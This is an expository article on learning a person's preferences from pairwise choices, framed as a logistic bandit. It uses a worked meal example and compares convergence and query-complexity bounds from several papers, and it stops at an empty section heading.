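# Finding a person's preferences as a logistic bandit problem: convergence and query bounds

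## How choices between two options become a logistic bandit

Preference identification is the task of learning what someone prefers from their answers. Often, a system repeatedly shows a person two options, and the person picks one each time. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) list online recommendation, web search ranking and the fine-tuning of large language models as places where such choices arise. They also give the usual reason for collecting these choices, which is that people compare two things more accurately than they rate one.

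A single choice between two options gives at most one bit of information about a person's preferences, and the person may choose differently if shown the same pair again. The system therefore has to select its questions carefully, and its designers would like to know in advance how many it will need.

Much of the mathematical work on finding a person's preferences makes two assumptions. The first is that an option's utility, a number for how much the person likes it, is a weighted sum of known features. The second is that the probability of choosing one option over another follows an S-shaped logistic curve in the difference between their utilities. Under these assumptions, the task becomes a logistic bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and receives a yes or a no whose probability depends on that vector. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine, because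 the learner can find out about a pair of options only by asking about it, just as a gambler can find out about a machine only by playing it.

### Meals as vectors

The example in this section is one person deciding what to eat. It is adapted from a test domain in a 2025 paper by Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* places food suggestions on two scales, "spiciness" and "veginess". Spiciness runs from −1 (no spice) to 1 (high spice), and veginess runs from −1 (animal protein) to 1 (plant-based protein). The arithmetic here uses four invented meals.

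| Meal | Spiciness | Plant content | Utility for this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Hot chicken wings | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Mild bean stew | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Roast chicken | −0.3 | −0.4 | −1.5 |

The two numbers that describe a meal form its feature vector; in general there are d of them. The person has a preference vector θ*, which holds one weight per feature and which the system cannot see. Here θ* = (1.8, 2.4), so this person likes spice and likes plants somewhat more. Its length is 3, the length that Pădurean and colleagues gave their simulated diners. Linear utility means that the utility of a meal is the inner product of the two vectors: for the curry, 1.8 × 0.3 + 2.4 × 0.4 = 1.5. (A taste for spice in plant dishes only would already break this assumption, unless the system had a feature for the combination.)

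In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the value a person feels for a thing fluctuates, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives the modern form of this idea, which adds independent noise to each utility. The probability of choosing the first option is then F(difference in utility), where F is the distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's model, while a logistic F gives the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

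Bradley and Terry's formula gives each option a positive worth w and sets the probability that the first beats the second to w₁/(w₁ + w₂). If the worth of an option is e raised to its utility, dividing top and bottom by w₁ turns the fraction into

μ(u₁ − u₂), where μ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

With linear utility, the difference u₁ − u₂ is θ*·φ₁ − θ*·φ₂, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of the two options. This equals θ*·(φ₁ − φ₂). Call φ₁ − φ₂ the comparison vector z. The person's choice is then a yes/no answer with

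P(yes) = μ(z·θ*),

which is exactly the answer that a logistic bandit returns for the vector z. Two questions from the meal pool will serve from here on. Curry against roast chicken has z = (0.6, 0.8) and a utility difference of 3, so the person picks the curry with probability μ(3), or 95.3%. Wings against bean stew has z = (0.8, −0.6) and a utility difference of zero, so the choice is a coin toss. Both comparison vectors have length 1. Showing a pair in the opposite order changes nothing of substance, because it flips the sign of z and swaps yes with no.

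In this model, the odds for two pairs of options can determine the odds for a third. The odds of choosing curry over wings are e^1.5, about 4.5 to 1, and the odds of choosing wings over roast chicken are the same. These odds multiply, so the odds of choosing curry over roast chicken must be about 20 to 1. If a person's odds for that last pair are different, no assignment of utilities fits all three pairs.

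### What the answers leave open

Adding 10 to every meal's utility changes neither the differences between utilities nor the choice probabilities, so choices determine utilities only up to a common additive constant. A feature with the same value for every meal in the pool also adds the same amount to every utility. If all four meals cost £8, the price entry in every comparison vector is zero, and the system learns nothing about how much this person minds paying. This does no harm until someone adds a meal with a different price, such as £20.

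Changing the length of θ* without changing its direction affects how consistently a person acts on their ranking of the four meals, but not the ranking itself. With length 1, this person chooses curry over roast chicken 73% of the time; with length 3, 95.3%; with length 6, 99.8%. At all three lengths, they are equally likely to choose wings or stew. The model measures utility in units of choice noise, so a person with mild tastes who chooses carefully can have the same θ* as a person with strong tastes who chooses carelessly.

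*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) models a person as gathering evidence until it reaches a barrier of height *a*. In this model, one can estimate only 2*a* times the utility difference from choices alone. This scaling doesn't change the ranking, so the estimate is still enough to find the best option.

A system can learn the length of a preference vector only from a person who sometimes chooses the lower-utility option. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), choices are noiseless, so a person answers yes exactly when z·θ* is at least zero. The reduction to comparison vectors still works, but doubling θ* doesn't change any answer. Ge and colleagues fix the scale by convention, using non-negative weights that add up to one.

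The formulation above assumes the features are known. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first learn the features from the choices of many users, then estimate one person's weights. In the first stage, multiplying the features by any invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scale and even the meaning of individual features are arbitrary. They add a penalty on long weight vectors to stabilise training. Once the features are learned, estimating a new user's weights is the problem described here.

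### Asking in rounds

The system starts with the pool, the feature vectors and, in most of the theory, an upper bound S on the length of θ*. In each round it uses the answers so far to choose a pair, and therefore a vector z from the available comparison vectors. The person answers yes with probability μ(z·θ*), which, given the question, does not depend on earlier answers. The system records the answer, then either asks another question or stops and reports a result. Pădurean and colleagues also require every comparison vector to have length at most 1. The four meals satisfy this because each lies at distance 0.5 from the origin.

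Two separate lines of research lead to this protocol. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) considers a learner that can only run noisy comparisons between K options. Part of the motivation was that some things, such as the taste of food, have no natural scale. The main application was a search engine that has to find the best of K ranking methods for a new customer from clicks on mixed lists of results. The options have no features, so comparing two of them gives no information about the others unless the learner can assume something about their order.

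*Parametric Bandits* (Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, 2010) gives every option a feature vector and sets its mean reward to μ of the inner product with an unknown θ*, where μ can be the logistic function or another increasing curve. The paper calls this model the generalized linear bandit. Its guarantee depends on the number of features d, not the number of options. This is a large advantage for preference questions, since 20 meals make 190 pairs and 40 images make 780. All the pairs share the same d weights, so each answer gives information about every pair.

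*Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits* (Jun, Jain and colleagues, 2020) treats duelling bandits as a logistic bandit problem. In its example, a shop shows a customer two items at a time to find the customer's favourite, and the probability that the customer picks one item over the other is μ applied to the difference in their scores. Jun, Jain and colleagues knew of no earlier work that treated duelling bandits this way. They call the setting "transductive" because the vectors the learner asks about differ from the vectors it finally chooses among. The learner asks about differences between items but recommends a single item, whereas an ordinary bandit plays the same options it may recommend.

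Jun and colleagues also calculate how much direct comparison can reduce the number of questions. Suppose two options both have a high utility r and differ by a small amount ε. Asking about each one separately ("do you like this?") takes on the order of e^r/ε² questions, since nearly every answer is yes, while asking the person to choose between them takes on the order of 1/ε². These counts exclude a preliminary phase of their method, which may need a number of questions that grows like e^r.

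### Four goals

Learning what someone prefers can mean at least four things, and the number of questions depends heavily on which one the system is after.

The most demanding goal is to estimate θ* itself, with error measured as the distance between the estimate and θ*. A system can predict the preferred option in every pair with a less accurate estimate. For example, the vector (0.9, 1.2) is half as long as this person's θ* and 1.5 away from it, but it still orders the meals correctly. Ge and colleagues treat these two goals separately. They check predicted preferences against the person's true utilities rather than the person's next answer, which contains noise. They measure the share of randomly drawn pairs that are predicted wrongly, which is more lenient than requiring every pair to be right.

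Often the system needs only the best option, which can be easy to find even when many near-duplicates make the full order hopeless to recover. The smallest utility difference that the system has to resolve is called the gap, Δ. When only the best meal in the pool is needed, Δ is 1.5, the difference between the curry and the next-best meals. If the person answered independently each time, a majority over five answers to "curry or wings?" would favour the curry with probability of about 95%. Ordering the whole pool would also require comparing wings and stew, which have equal utility, so there is no right answer. If they differed by 0.01, a majority vote would need roughly 100,000 answers to that one question to favour the better meal with the same probability.

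The fourth goal is low regret, which makes sense when the person has to live with the options the system shows. Regret is the total loss over all rounds compared with always taking the best action. Ben Yahmed and colleagues define two versions for pairs. Average regret is the utility of the best option minus the mean utility of the two options shown, and weak regret is the utility of the best option minus that of the better option shown. Showing curry and roast chicken gives an average regret of 1.5 and a weak regret of zero, while showing wings and stew gives 1.5 for both. Yue and colleagues define strong regret using probabilities. For each option shown, they take the probability that the best option would beat it and subtract one half, then add the two results. Strong regret is 0.45 for curry and roast chicken and 0.64 for wings and stew.

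A system with this goal has a reason not to ask informative questions. Offering curry against curry incurs no regret on any of these measures, but the comparison vector is zero, so the answer gives no information. The other three goals do not penalize showing bad meals. *Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which only the final recommendation counts. It uses simple regret, the loss from that recommendation alone, which gives partial credit for choosing the second-best option. It stresses that in a logistic bandit the best options to recommend need not be the most useful ones to ask about.

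### When the questions stop

For the goals that end in a report, there are two conventions for when to stop asking questions. Under fixed confidence, the system continues until the probability of error is low enough. Jun and colleagues require the probability of a wrong recommendation to stay below a chosen δ for every θ*. The number of questions is then random, and the aim is to bound the query complexity, which is the number of questions the method needs to reach the stated accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

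Pădurean and colleagues use a stopping rule of this type. Their method maintains a confidence set of preference vectors, which contains the true vector with probability at least 1 − δ. In each round, it finds the current favourite and searches the set for the vector under which a rival beats that favourite by the most. The questions end once this margin is at most a tolerance ε, because then no vector in the set makes the favourite worse than any rival by more than ε.

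Under a fixed budget, the person answers T questions and the system then has to recommend something, however uncertain it is. Liu and colleagues use a fixed budget for settings such as a pilot study, where a limited period of data collection comes before deployment. Another reason to fix the budget is that people have limited patience. In their trials with people, Pădurean and colleagues set it at 10 questions about food and 20 about images to keep the effort manageable. Fixed confidence guarantees the quality of the result but doesn't limit the number of questions, so the interview can run long if the person's two favourites are nearly tied.

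### What one answer is worth

Suppose the person has picked the curry over roast chicken and the wings over the stew. For a candidate vector θ = (θ₁, θ₂), the probability of these two answers is

μ(0.6θ₁ + 0.8θ₂) × μ(0.8θ₁ − 0.6θ₂).

This product is the likelihood when viewed as a function of θ, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the vector that maximizes it. The likelihood is 0.25 at θ = (0, 0) and 0.953 × 0.5, or 0.476, at the true θ*. It has no maximum here because lengthening a vector that agrees with both answers always raises both factors. The estimate therefore diverges, as it does whenever some vector agrees with every answer so far.

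Two fixes are common. Pădurean and colleagues search only among vectors of length at most S, while Liu and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the squared length. With S = 3, the estimate here is (2.97, 0.42) and the likelihood is 0.80, well above its value at the true vector. The person was as likely to reject wings as to choose them, but that choice led to an estimate of a strong taste for spice. Curry and wings also have exactly the same estimated score, so the system cannot yet identify a favourite.

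More answers fix this. Suppose the person answers each question 20 times and chooses the curry 19 times and the wings 10 times, close to the expected counts. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero means that the sum over all answers of (y − μ(z·θ))z is zero, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Filippi and colleagues define the estimate by this equation. Because the two comparison vectors point in different directions, the fitted probability for each question has to equal the observed share of yes answers. The estimated utility difference is therefore the logarithm of the observed odds, which is log(19/1) = 2.94 for curry over chicken and log(10/10) = 0 for wings over stew. The θ that gives both differences is (1.77, 2.36), close to the true (1.8, 2.4).

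When one option almost always wins, its estimated lead depends on the few times it loses. If the curry had won 18 times instead of 19, its estimated lead over roast chicken would fall from 2.94 to 2.20. If the wings had won 11 times instead of 10, their estimated lead over the stew would rise only from 0 to 0.20.

The Fisher information measures this difference. For a yes/no answer with probability p, the information about the utility difference u is the squared rate at which p changes with u, divided by the variance p(1 − p). On the logistic curve, the rate of change is also p(1 − p), so the information equals the slope of the curve. The slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at a tie, but only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, about a fifth as much, when the answer is 95% predictable. For example, moving the utility difference from 0 to 0.5 raises the probability from 50% to 62%, while moving it from 3 to 3.5 raises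 the probability only from 95.3% to 97.1%, a change that takes many answers to detect.

With several features, an answer gives more information about θ in some directions than in others. The Fisher information matrix H is the sum over questions of the slope at z·θ times z zᵀ, the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of z. For curry against chicken, the products are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.64, and the slope is 0.0452. For wings against stew, they are 0.64, −0.48 and 0.36, and the slope is 0.25. After one answer to each question, H at the true θ* has diagonal entries of 0.36 × 0.0452 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.176 for spiciness and 0.64 × 0.0452 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.119 for plant content. The off-diagonal entry is 0.48 × 0.0452 − 0.48 × 0.25 = −0.098.

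Jun and colleagues recall the standard statistical result that, with many answers, the error in an estimated utility difference z·θ is roughly normal with variance zᵀH⁻¹z. For one answer to each question, the formula gives 22.1 along the curry–chicken direction and 4 along the wings–stew direction. After 20 answers to each, the standard errors are about 1.05 and 0.45.

The information a question provides also scales with the square of its comparison vector's length. A tie between two similar dishes whose comparison vector has length 0.4 provides 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, slightly less than the lopsided question about curry and roast chicken. The one-fifth figure therefore holds only for comparison vectors of equal length.

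Shenfeld and colleagues use this measure to choose the next question, taking the pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z at the current estimate. With the H just computed, this rule would pick curry against roast chicken again, even though the answer is predictable, because the estimate is least certain in that direction. That is useful if the system needs to estimate the length of θ*. To find the best meal, it still needs to know whether curry beats wings, and one direct answer to that question gives about the same precision on the difference as two answers, one to each of the other two questions.

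Even where the slope is low, a handful of answers will show that this person prefers curry to roast chicken, but these near-certain answers don't determine how strong the preference is.

### κ, the price of predictable answers

Most guarantees for logistic bandits include a constant that measures how flat the logistic curve can get. Liu and colleagues write the inverse of the slope at a utility difference u as 2 + e^u + e^(−u), which gives the following values.

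| Utility difference | Probability of the likelier answer | Inverse slope | Answers needed to match one tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 22 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 5,500 |

The last column again assumes comparison vectors of equal length. At a difference of 10, the person gives the less likely answer about once in 22,000 questions, and until that happens it is hard to tell from the answers whether the difference is 10 or 12.

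κ is the largest inverse slope over the available comparisons. In the meal pool the most lopsided question has a difference of 3, so κ is 22. For a person with the same tastes and a θ* of length 10, the same pool has a κ of 22,000. Nothing about the meals has changed; this person merely chooses more consistently, and a bound proportional to κ becomes a thousand times worse. Such a bound treats every question as if it were the least informative one in the pool, which is why so much of the later theory tries to remove κ from its leading terms.

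Papers define κ and the bound S differently. Jun and colleagues use κ for the smallest slope, so their 1/κ corresponds to κ here. Filippi and colleagues call this slope c_μ in their assumptions and take the minimum over every preference vector the learner considers possible, not only the true one. When S limits the length of θ* and comparison vectors have length at most 1, utility differences are at most S and κ grows like e^S. Ben Yahmed and colleagues use S to limit the utility of each option, so differences can reach 2S and κ grows like e^(2S). With S = 5, κ can reach 150 under the first convention and 22,000 under the second.

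Liu and colleagues also use κ_best, the inverse slope at the best action only. Its value depends on what counts as an action. If the system compares every meal with roast chicken, the best action is the curry, with a difference of 3, and κ_best is 22. If the system can show any two meals and incurs regret for both, the best action is to show the curry twice. The difference is then 0, so κ_best is 4 regardless of the length of θ*.

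## Proofs that the estimated preferences converge

As answers to enough different questions accumulate, the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ approaches the person's true preference vector θ*. The classical result describes the limit of infinitely many answers. Later results bound the error after a finite number. They differ mainly in whether κ multiplies the bound and whether the system may use earlier answers to choose later questions.

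That limit is the normal approximation already used for the two meal questions. As Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, state it, the error θ̂ − θ* has covariance H⁻¹, which gives a standard error for any direction x:

se(x) = √(xᵀH⁻¹x).

The direction x can be a question that the system has not asked. The curry and the wings differ by (−0.1, 0.7), which is half the curry–chicken vector minus half the wings–stew vector. After 20 answers each to the curry–chicken and wings–stew questions, the variance of the curry's estimated lead over the wings is 0.25 × (22.1 + 4)/20 = 0.33. The standard error is therefore 0.57, and a 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.12. Since the true lead is 1.5, the interval would exclude zero about three times out of four.

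This calculation applies an asymptotic result to 40 answers. The probability that this person picks the curry over the roast chicken 20 times in a row is 38%, and if that happens the estimate diverges. A finite-sample proof has to establish how many answers make divergence rare, and what error bound holds beyond that number.

### The common first step

Let z₁, …, z_t be the comparison vectors of the questions asked and y₁, …, y_t the answers. The noise in answer i is η_i = y_i − μ(z_i·θ*), the answer minus its true probability. The estimate solves Σ(y_i − μ(z_i·θ̂))z_i = 0, and substituting the noise gives

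Σ η_i z_i = Σ (μ(z_i·θ̂) − μ(z_i·θ*)) z_i.

Each difference on the right equals z_i·(θ̂ − θ*) times the average slope of the logistic curve between z_i·θ* and z_i·θ̂. Let w be the left side and G be the sum of z_i z_iᵀ weighted by these average slopes. Then w = G(θ̂ − θ*), so the error θ̂ − θ* is G⁻¹w.

G has the same form as H, but it uses the average slope between θ* and θ̂ instead of the slope at θ*. That average depends on the unknown error, so every proof has to replace G with something easier to handle and then bound the noise vector w.

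Li and colleagues use the crudest replacement, the smallest slope anywhere near θ*. With V for the plain sum of z_i z_iᵀ and κ for the largest inverse slope (they use the letter for the smallest slope), their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3σκ √(log(1/δ)) √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Here σ is the size of the noise, which is ½ for yes/no answers. The bound shrinks at the right rate as answers accumulate, and it holds for any direction x, where a bound based only on the length of θ̂ − θ* would be loose. But the factor κ is larger than it should be, because H is at least V/κ and so the normal limit never gives a standard error above √κ √(xᵀV⁻¹x). Filippi and colleagues had already suggested, from a similar argument, that √κ should suffice.

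The burn-in is the more serious cost. The theorem applies only once the smallest eigenvalue of V, which measures how much the system has asked about the least explored direction, reaches

512 M²σ²κ⁴ (d² + log(1/δ)),

where M = ¼ bounds the curvature of the logistic curve. With comparison vectors of length at most 1, the d eigenvalues of V add up to at most the number of questions, so the system needs at least d times this many. The burn-in comes from the first half of the proof, which has to bring θ̂ close to θ* before a second-order expansion around θ* can take over.

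### Self-concordance

The slope μ′ = μ(1 − μ) has the derivative μ″ = μ′(1 − 2μ). Because 1 − 2μ lies between −1 and 1, |μ″| ≤ μ′. This property, called self-concordance, means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 for each unit of utility, so the slope itself changes by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7. For instance, the slope is 0.045 at a utility difference of 3 and 0.105 at a difference of 2, which is 2.3 times as large.

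*Almost Free* (Liu, Ayoub and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of what this saves. On the range from −s to s, dividing the largest |μ″| by the smallest μ′ gives a number of order e^s. But these extremes occur at different points, and at any single point the ratio is at most 1. The paper also proves that a wide class of answer distributions is self-concordant, including Poisson counts and exponential waiting times, although the constant can then grow with the parameter.

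*Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020) uses self-concordance to compare G with H. If two utility differences are a distance D apart, the average slope between them is at least the slope at either end divided by 1 + D. When θ̂ and θ* both have length at most S, D is at most 2S, so G is at least H/(1 + 2S). The factor 1 + 2S grows linearly with S, while the factor it replaces, κ, grows exponentially. With S = 10, 1 + 2S is 21 and κ is about 22,000.

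The other half of their proof bounds w using only the fact that the system picks each question before it receives the answer, so the questions need not be fixed in advance. For any fixed vector ξ of length at most 1, consider the quantity exp(ξ·w − ξᵀHξ) after t answers. The term ξᵀHξ is large enough that the quantity's expected value after the next answer is never above its current value, whatever rule selects the questions. A non-negative quantity with this property that starts at 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. Faury and colleagues average these quantities over many choices of ξ. If w were large compared with H, the average would be large too, so with probability at least 1 − δ, w stays small compared with H at every round.

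For a penalised estimate that lies within the ball of radius S, the resulting confidence set contains every θ in that ball with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ (1 + 2S)γ_t,

where λ is the weight of the penalty (which also adds λ to the diagonal of H) and

γ_t = √λ(S + ½) + (2/√λ) log(2^d (1 + t/(4dλ))^(d/2)/δ).

If the estimate falls outside the ball, they move it inside and double the radius. γ_t is of order √(d log T) if λ is set to d log T for a planned T questions, and of order d log t if λ is constant.

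The true vector is in the set at all rounds simultaneously, so the error in any direction x is at most (1 + 2S)γ_t se(x). An interval based on the normal limit uses the same se(x) but multiplies it by a constant such as 1.96. The multiplier (1 + 2S)γ_t contains √d because the guarantee covers every direction and every rule for choosing questions.

κ does reappear when the system needs the error in a predicted choice probability. It then sits in a second term proportional to xᵀV⁻¹x, which falls as one over the number of answers, while the leading term falls as one over the square root. The regret bounds that followed make heavy use of this separation.

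### Questions fixed in advance

For a system that writes down all its questions before hearing any answers, Jun and colleagues remove the √d. Let k be the number of distinct questions. Their theorem states that, for any one direction x and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3.5 se(x) √(log(2(2 + k)/δ)).

The bound contains neither κ nor S, and the estimate needs no penalty. Because se(x) depends on the unknown θ*, the paper also gives a version that evaluates H at the estimate, with 5.2 in place of 3.5.

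The bound still requires a burn-in, because se(z_i)² must be at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + k)/δ)) for every question z_i on the list. The answers must therefore already determine each of these utility differences fairly well. In the worst case, this requires the smallest eigenvalue of V to be of order dκ, which improves on Li and colleagues' d²κ⁴ by a factor of dκ³. Favourable cases need far fewer answers, and Jun and colleagues construct one in which the number grows only polynomially with the length of θ*.

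The proof starts from the error G⁻¹w and writes G = H + E, where E collects the differences between average slopes and slopes at θ*. This decomposition gives

x·(θ̂ − θ*) = xᵀH⁻¹w − xᵀH⁻¹E G⁻¹w.

The first term is what the error would be if the logistic curve were straight between θ* and θ̂. It is the sum of η_i times xᵀH⁻¹z_i, and because the answers did not influence which questions were asked, the summands are independent with mean zero. The variance of η_i is the slope at z_i·θ*, so the variance of the sum is xᵀH⁻¹H H⁻¹x = se(x)². Bernstein's inequality, which uses variance to limit a sum of bounded independent terms, then keeps the first term within a multiple of se(x)√(log(1/δ)). Hoeffding's inequality is more common for such sums, but it uses only the range of each term and would have put κ back into the bound.

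The second term is the effect of curvature. Let D be the largest error |z_i·(θ̂ − θ*)| over the questions on the list. If D is small, no slope changes much between θ* and θ̂, and self-concordance turns this into a bound on E of about D times H. Together with a bound on the whole of w, which does contain √d, the second term is at most of order

se(x) · D · √(d + log(1/δ)).

This seems circular, because D is itself an estimation error. Jun and colleagues exploit the circularity by applying the decomposition to each question z_i on the list. Writing ξ for the largest se(z_i), they obtain, up to constants,

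D ≤ ξ√(log(1/δ)) + ξ√(d + log(1/δ)) · D.

The burn-in makes the coefficient of D on the right smaller than 1, so the D terms can be collected on the left. For example, if D ≤ 0.1 + 0.5D, then D ≤ 0.2. The largest error is therefore of order ξ√(log(1/δ)), and substituting this into the second term shows that the second term is no larger than the first. The √d disappears because it multiplied only D, which the burn-in keeps small. The final bound contains k because the proof uses Bernstein's inequality once for each distinct question.

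It is unclear whether the burn-in has to be this strict. In numerical checks, Jun and colleagues found that ξ² had to stay below some constant, but they found no case in which it had to shrink as 1/d.

### What adaptive questions break

Suppose the system asks "wings or stew?" and repeats the question if the person chooses stew, but asks about another pair if they choose wings. Anyone who sees the list of questions can then infer the first answer. That answer was random when the person gave it, but it is no longer random given the list.

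The estimate is also biased. Half the time the system records a single choice of wings, so the share of wings is 100%. A quarter of the time it records stew and then wings, a share of 50%, and in the remaining quarter it records stew twice, a share of 0%. The average share is 62.5%, while the true probability of choosing wings is 50%.

If answers influence later questions, the proof fails at the sum of η_i times xᵀH⁻¹z_i. H contains all the questions, including those asked after answer i, so the weight on η_i depends on η_i itself. The summands are then no longer independent, and their means need not be zero, so Bernstein's inequality for independent terms does not apply.

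Jun and colleagues point this out and never apply the version with the constant 5.2 in their bandit analysis. Their method for finding the best option works in batches. It fixes every question in a batch before the batch begins and then estimates from that batch's answers alone, which restores the fixed design but discards the earlier answers. One of Li and colleagues' algorithms also sorts its data to obtain independent samples, but Jun and colleagues report a flaw in it that invalidates its regret bound. For their simpler algorithm, which chooses questions based on earlier answers, Li and colleagues use a martingale bound that also contains a √d.

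### Keeping every vector that fits

The sets so far measure distance from an estimate. Another way to build a confidence set is to keep every preference vector that explains the answers almost as well as the best one does. Let L(θ) be the loss, meaning minus the logarithm of the likelihood. The set at round t is

all θ of length at most S with L(θ) − L(θ̂) ≤ β_t.

Pădurean and colleagues use this set in UserAlign, their method for picking a person's preferred response from a pool that a generative model has produced. Their β_t is

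β_t = 10d log(St/(4d) + e) + 2((e − 2) + S) log(1/δ).

They take this expression from Lee, Yun and Jun (2023), *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion*, where it appears as β_t². Lee and colleagues credit the first confidence set of this form to a 2021 paper by Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, whose threshold was of order dS³ log t. The newer threshold is of order (d + S) log t and likewise holds at all rounds simultaneously and for adaptively chosen questions.

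Their proof uses a hypothetical forecaster who states a probability for each answer before hearing it. The loss of θ* minus that of θ̂ can then be split into two parts. The first part, the forecaster's loss minus that of θ̂, is the forecaster's regret, and an existing algorithm for online logistic regression keeps it to order d log(St/d). The second part, the loss of θ* minus the forecaster's, can be large only by chance, because θ* gives the true probabilities. A martingale inequality bounds the effect of chance by a multiple of S log(1/δ), and self-concordance helps to show that the forecaster's own inaccuracy offsets the remaining variance. The forecasting algorithm would be slow, but nobody has to run it because the proof only requires that it exist.

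The set is convex because the logistic loss is convex, so a computer can search it efficiently. If the optimiser finds a θ′ slightly worse than θ̂, using L(θ′) in the definition can only enlarge the set, so it still contains θ* with the stated probability. A set centred on the estimate would shift instead.

For a short interview, however, the threshold is very high. For the earlier 40 answers (19 of 20 for the curry and 10 of 20 for the wings), β₄₀ is about 80 with S = 3 and δ = 0.05. The worst-fitting vector of length at most 3 points in exactly the wrong direction, but its loss exceeds the minimum by only 54, so the set still contains every vector of length at most 3.

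The version of UserAlign that Pădurean and colleagues recommend therefore adds a shortcut. It treats every answer as noise-free and also discards each vector that disagrees with any answer so far. This shrinks the set quickly, but the coverage guarantee no longer holds for a person who sometimes picks the lower-utility option. The person in the meal example has a 62% chance of picking the roast chicken at least once in 20 tries, and a single such answer discards θ*.

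### One comparison under five bounds

To compare the bounds on the meals example, suppose the system asks its two questions equally often, the answers arrive in exactly their expected proportions, and δ is 0.05. The estimated lead of the curry over the wings is then 1.5. Once a bound extends less than 1.5 below this estimate, it establishes that the curry is better.

Under Jun and colleagues' theorem, k = 2, so the multiplier of se(x) is 3.5 × √(log 160) = 7.9. The burn-in requires 22.1/n ≤ 1/(2 + log 480), where n is the number of answers to each question, so n must be at least 181. At n = 181, se(x) is 0.19 and the width is 7.9 × 0.19 = 1.50, just below the true lead. The same calculation for the other bounds gives the following totals.

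| Bound | Questions may depend on answers | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal limit | no | 24 |
| Jun and colleagues | no | 362 |
| Lee and colleagues | yes | about 970 |
| Faury and colleagues (λ = 7) | yes | about 95,000 |
| Li and colleagues | no | about 1.3 billion |

The figure of 24 is not a guarantee, because with 12 answers to each question, the person is more likely than not to choose the curry over the roast chicken every time, which leaves no finite estimate. Some burn-in that grows with κ is unavoidable for this pair of questions, since the system can't estimate how rare the rare answer is until it has received one.

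Nearly all of the 1.3 billion comes from the fourth power of κ in the burn-in; without the burn-in, Li and colleagues' error bound would need about 13,000 answers. Their κ is 57, compared with 22 for the meal pool, because they take it over all vectors within distance 1 of θ*. Faury and colleagues' total is high because of the constants in (1 + 2S)γ_t, which is about 127 in this example. The likelihood-ratio set needs less than three times as many answers as the fixed-design theorem, and it allows adaptive questions and covers every direction instead of just one. These totals are not predictions of a system's typical error, which for large samples stays close to the normal limit.

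### From a confidence set to the next question

A confidence set also shows where the system is still uncertain, so it can be used to choose the next query. PReF, the personalisation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, defines the uncertainty of a pair with comparison vector z as the largest value of |z·θ − z·θ̂| over all θ in the set. The system then queries the user about the pair with the greatest uncertainty.

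Their first lemma takes its confidence set from Faury and colleagues, with a radius of order d log(t/δ). The set is awkward to search because H(θ) changes with θ, which means that its boundary is not an ellipsoid. Their second lemma replaces H(θ) with H at the current estimate. This produces an ordinary ellipsoid, but its radius gains a factor of e^d. By the third lemma, the uncertainty of a pair is then simply

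√(zᵀH⁻¹z) × the radius.

The radius is the same for every pair, so it does not affect which pair comes first. Among vectors of a given length, the uncertainty is greatest along the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. Shenfeld and colleagues have a language model generate one response with features close to ½ν and another with features close to −½ν, so they do not have to search a fixed pool for this pair.

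In the meal example, after equal numbers of answers, ν is (0.6, 0.8) if H uses the true slopes. The points ν/2 and −ν/2 are then (0.3, 0.4) and (−0.3, −0.4), the lentil curry and the roast chicken, which is the same pair the rule picked before. The rule keeps asking about this pair until that direction is no longer the less certain one, and in the long run about 85% of the questions would be curry against chicken.

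The factor e^d, which is 7.4 for two features and about 22,000 for ten, looks like a by-product of the proof. Self-concordance suggests a factor that depends instead on the length of the preference vector. If both vectors have length at most S, the slopes at the two differ by a factor of at most e^(2S), and the radius grows by a factor of at most e^S. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the exponential dependence in a footnote, noting that it does not explicitly affect the selection rule and that they expect a finer analysis could tighten it.

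All three lemmas concern what the confidence set contains and how uncertain a given pair is. None shows how fast the set shrinks when the system follows the rule, so they don't bound the number of questions. The claim that PReF needs only 10 to 20 questions rests on experiments. A proof would also need a stopping rule and an argument that the chosen questions reduce the uncertainty fast enough.

### Answers that rank several things

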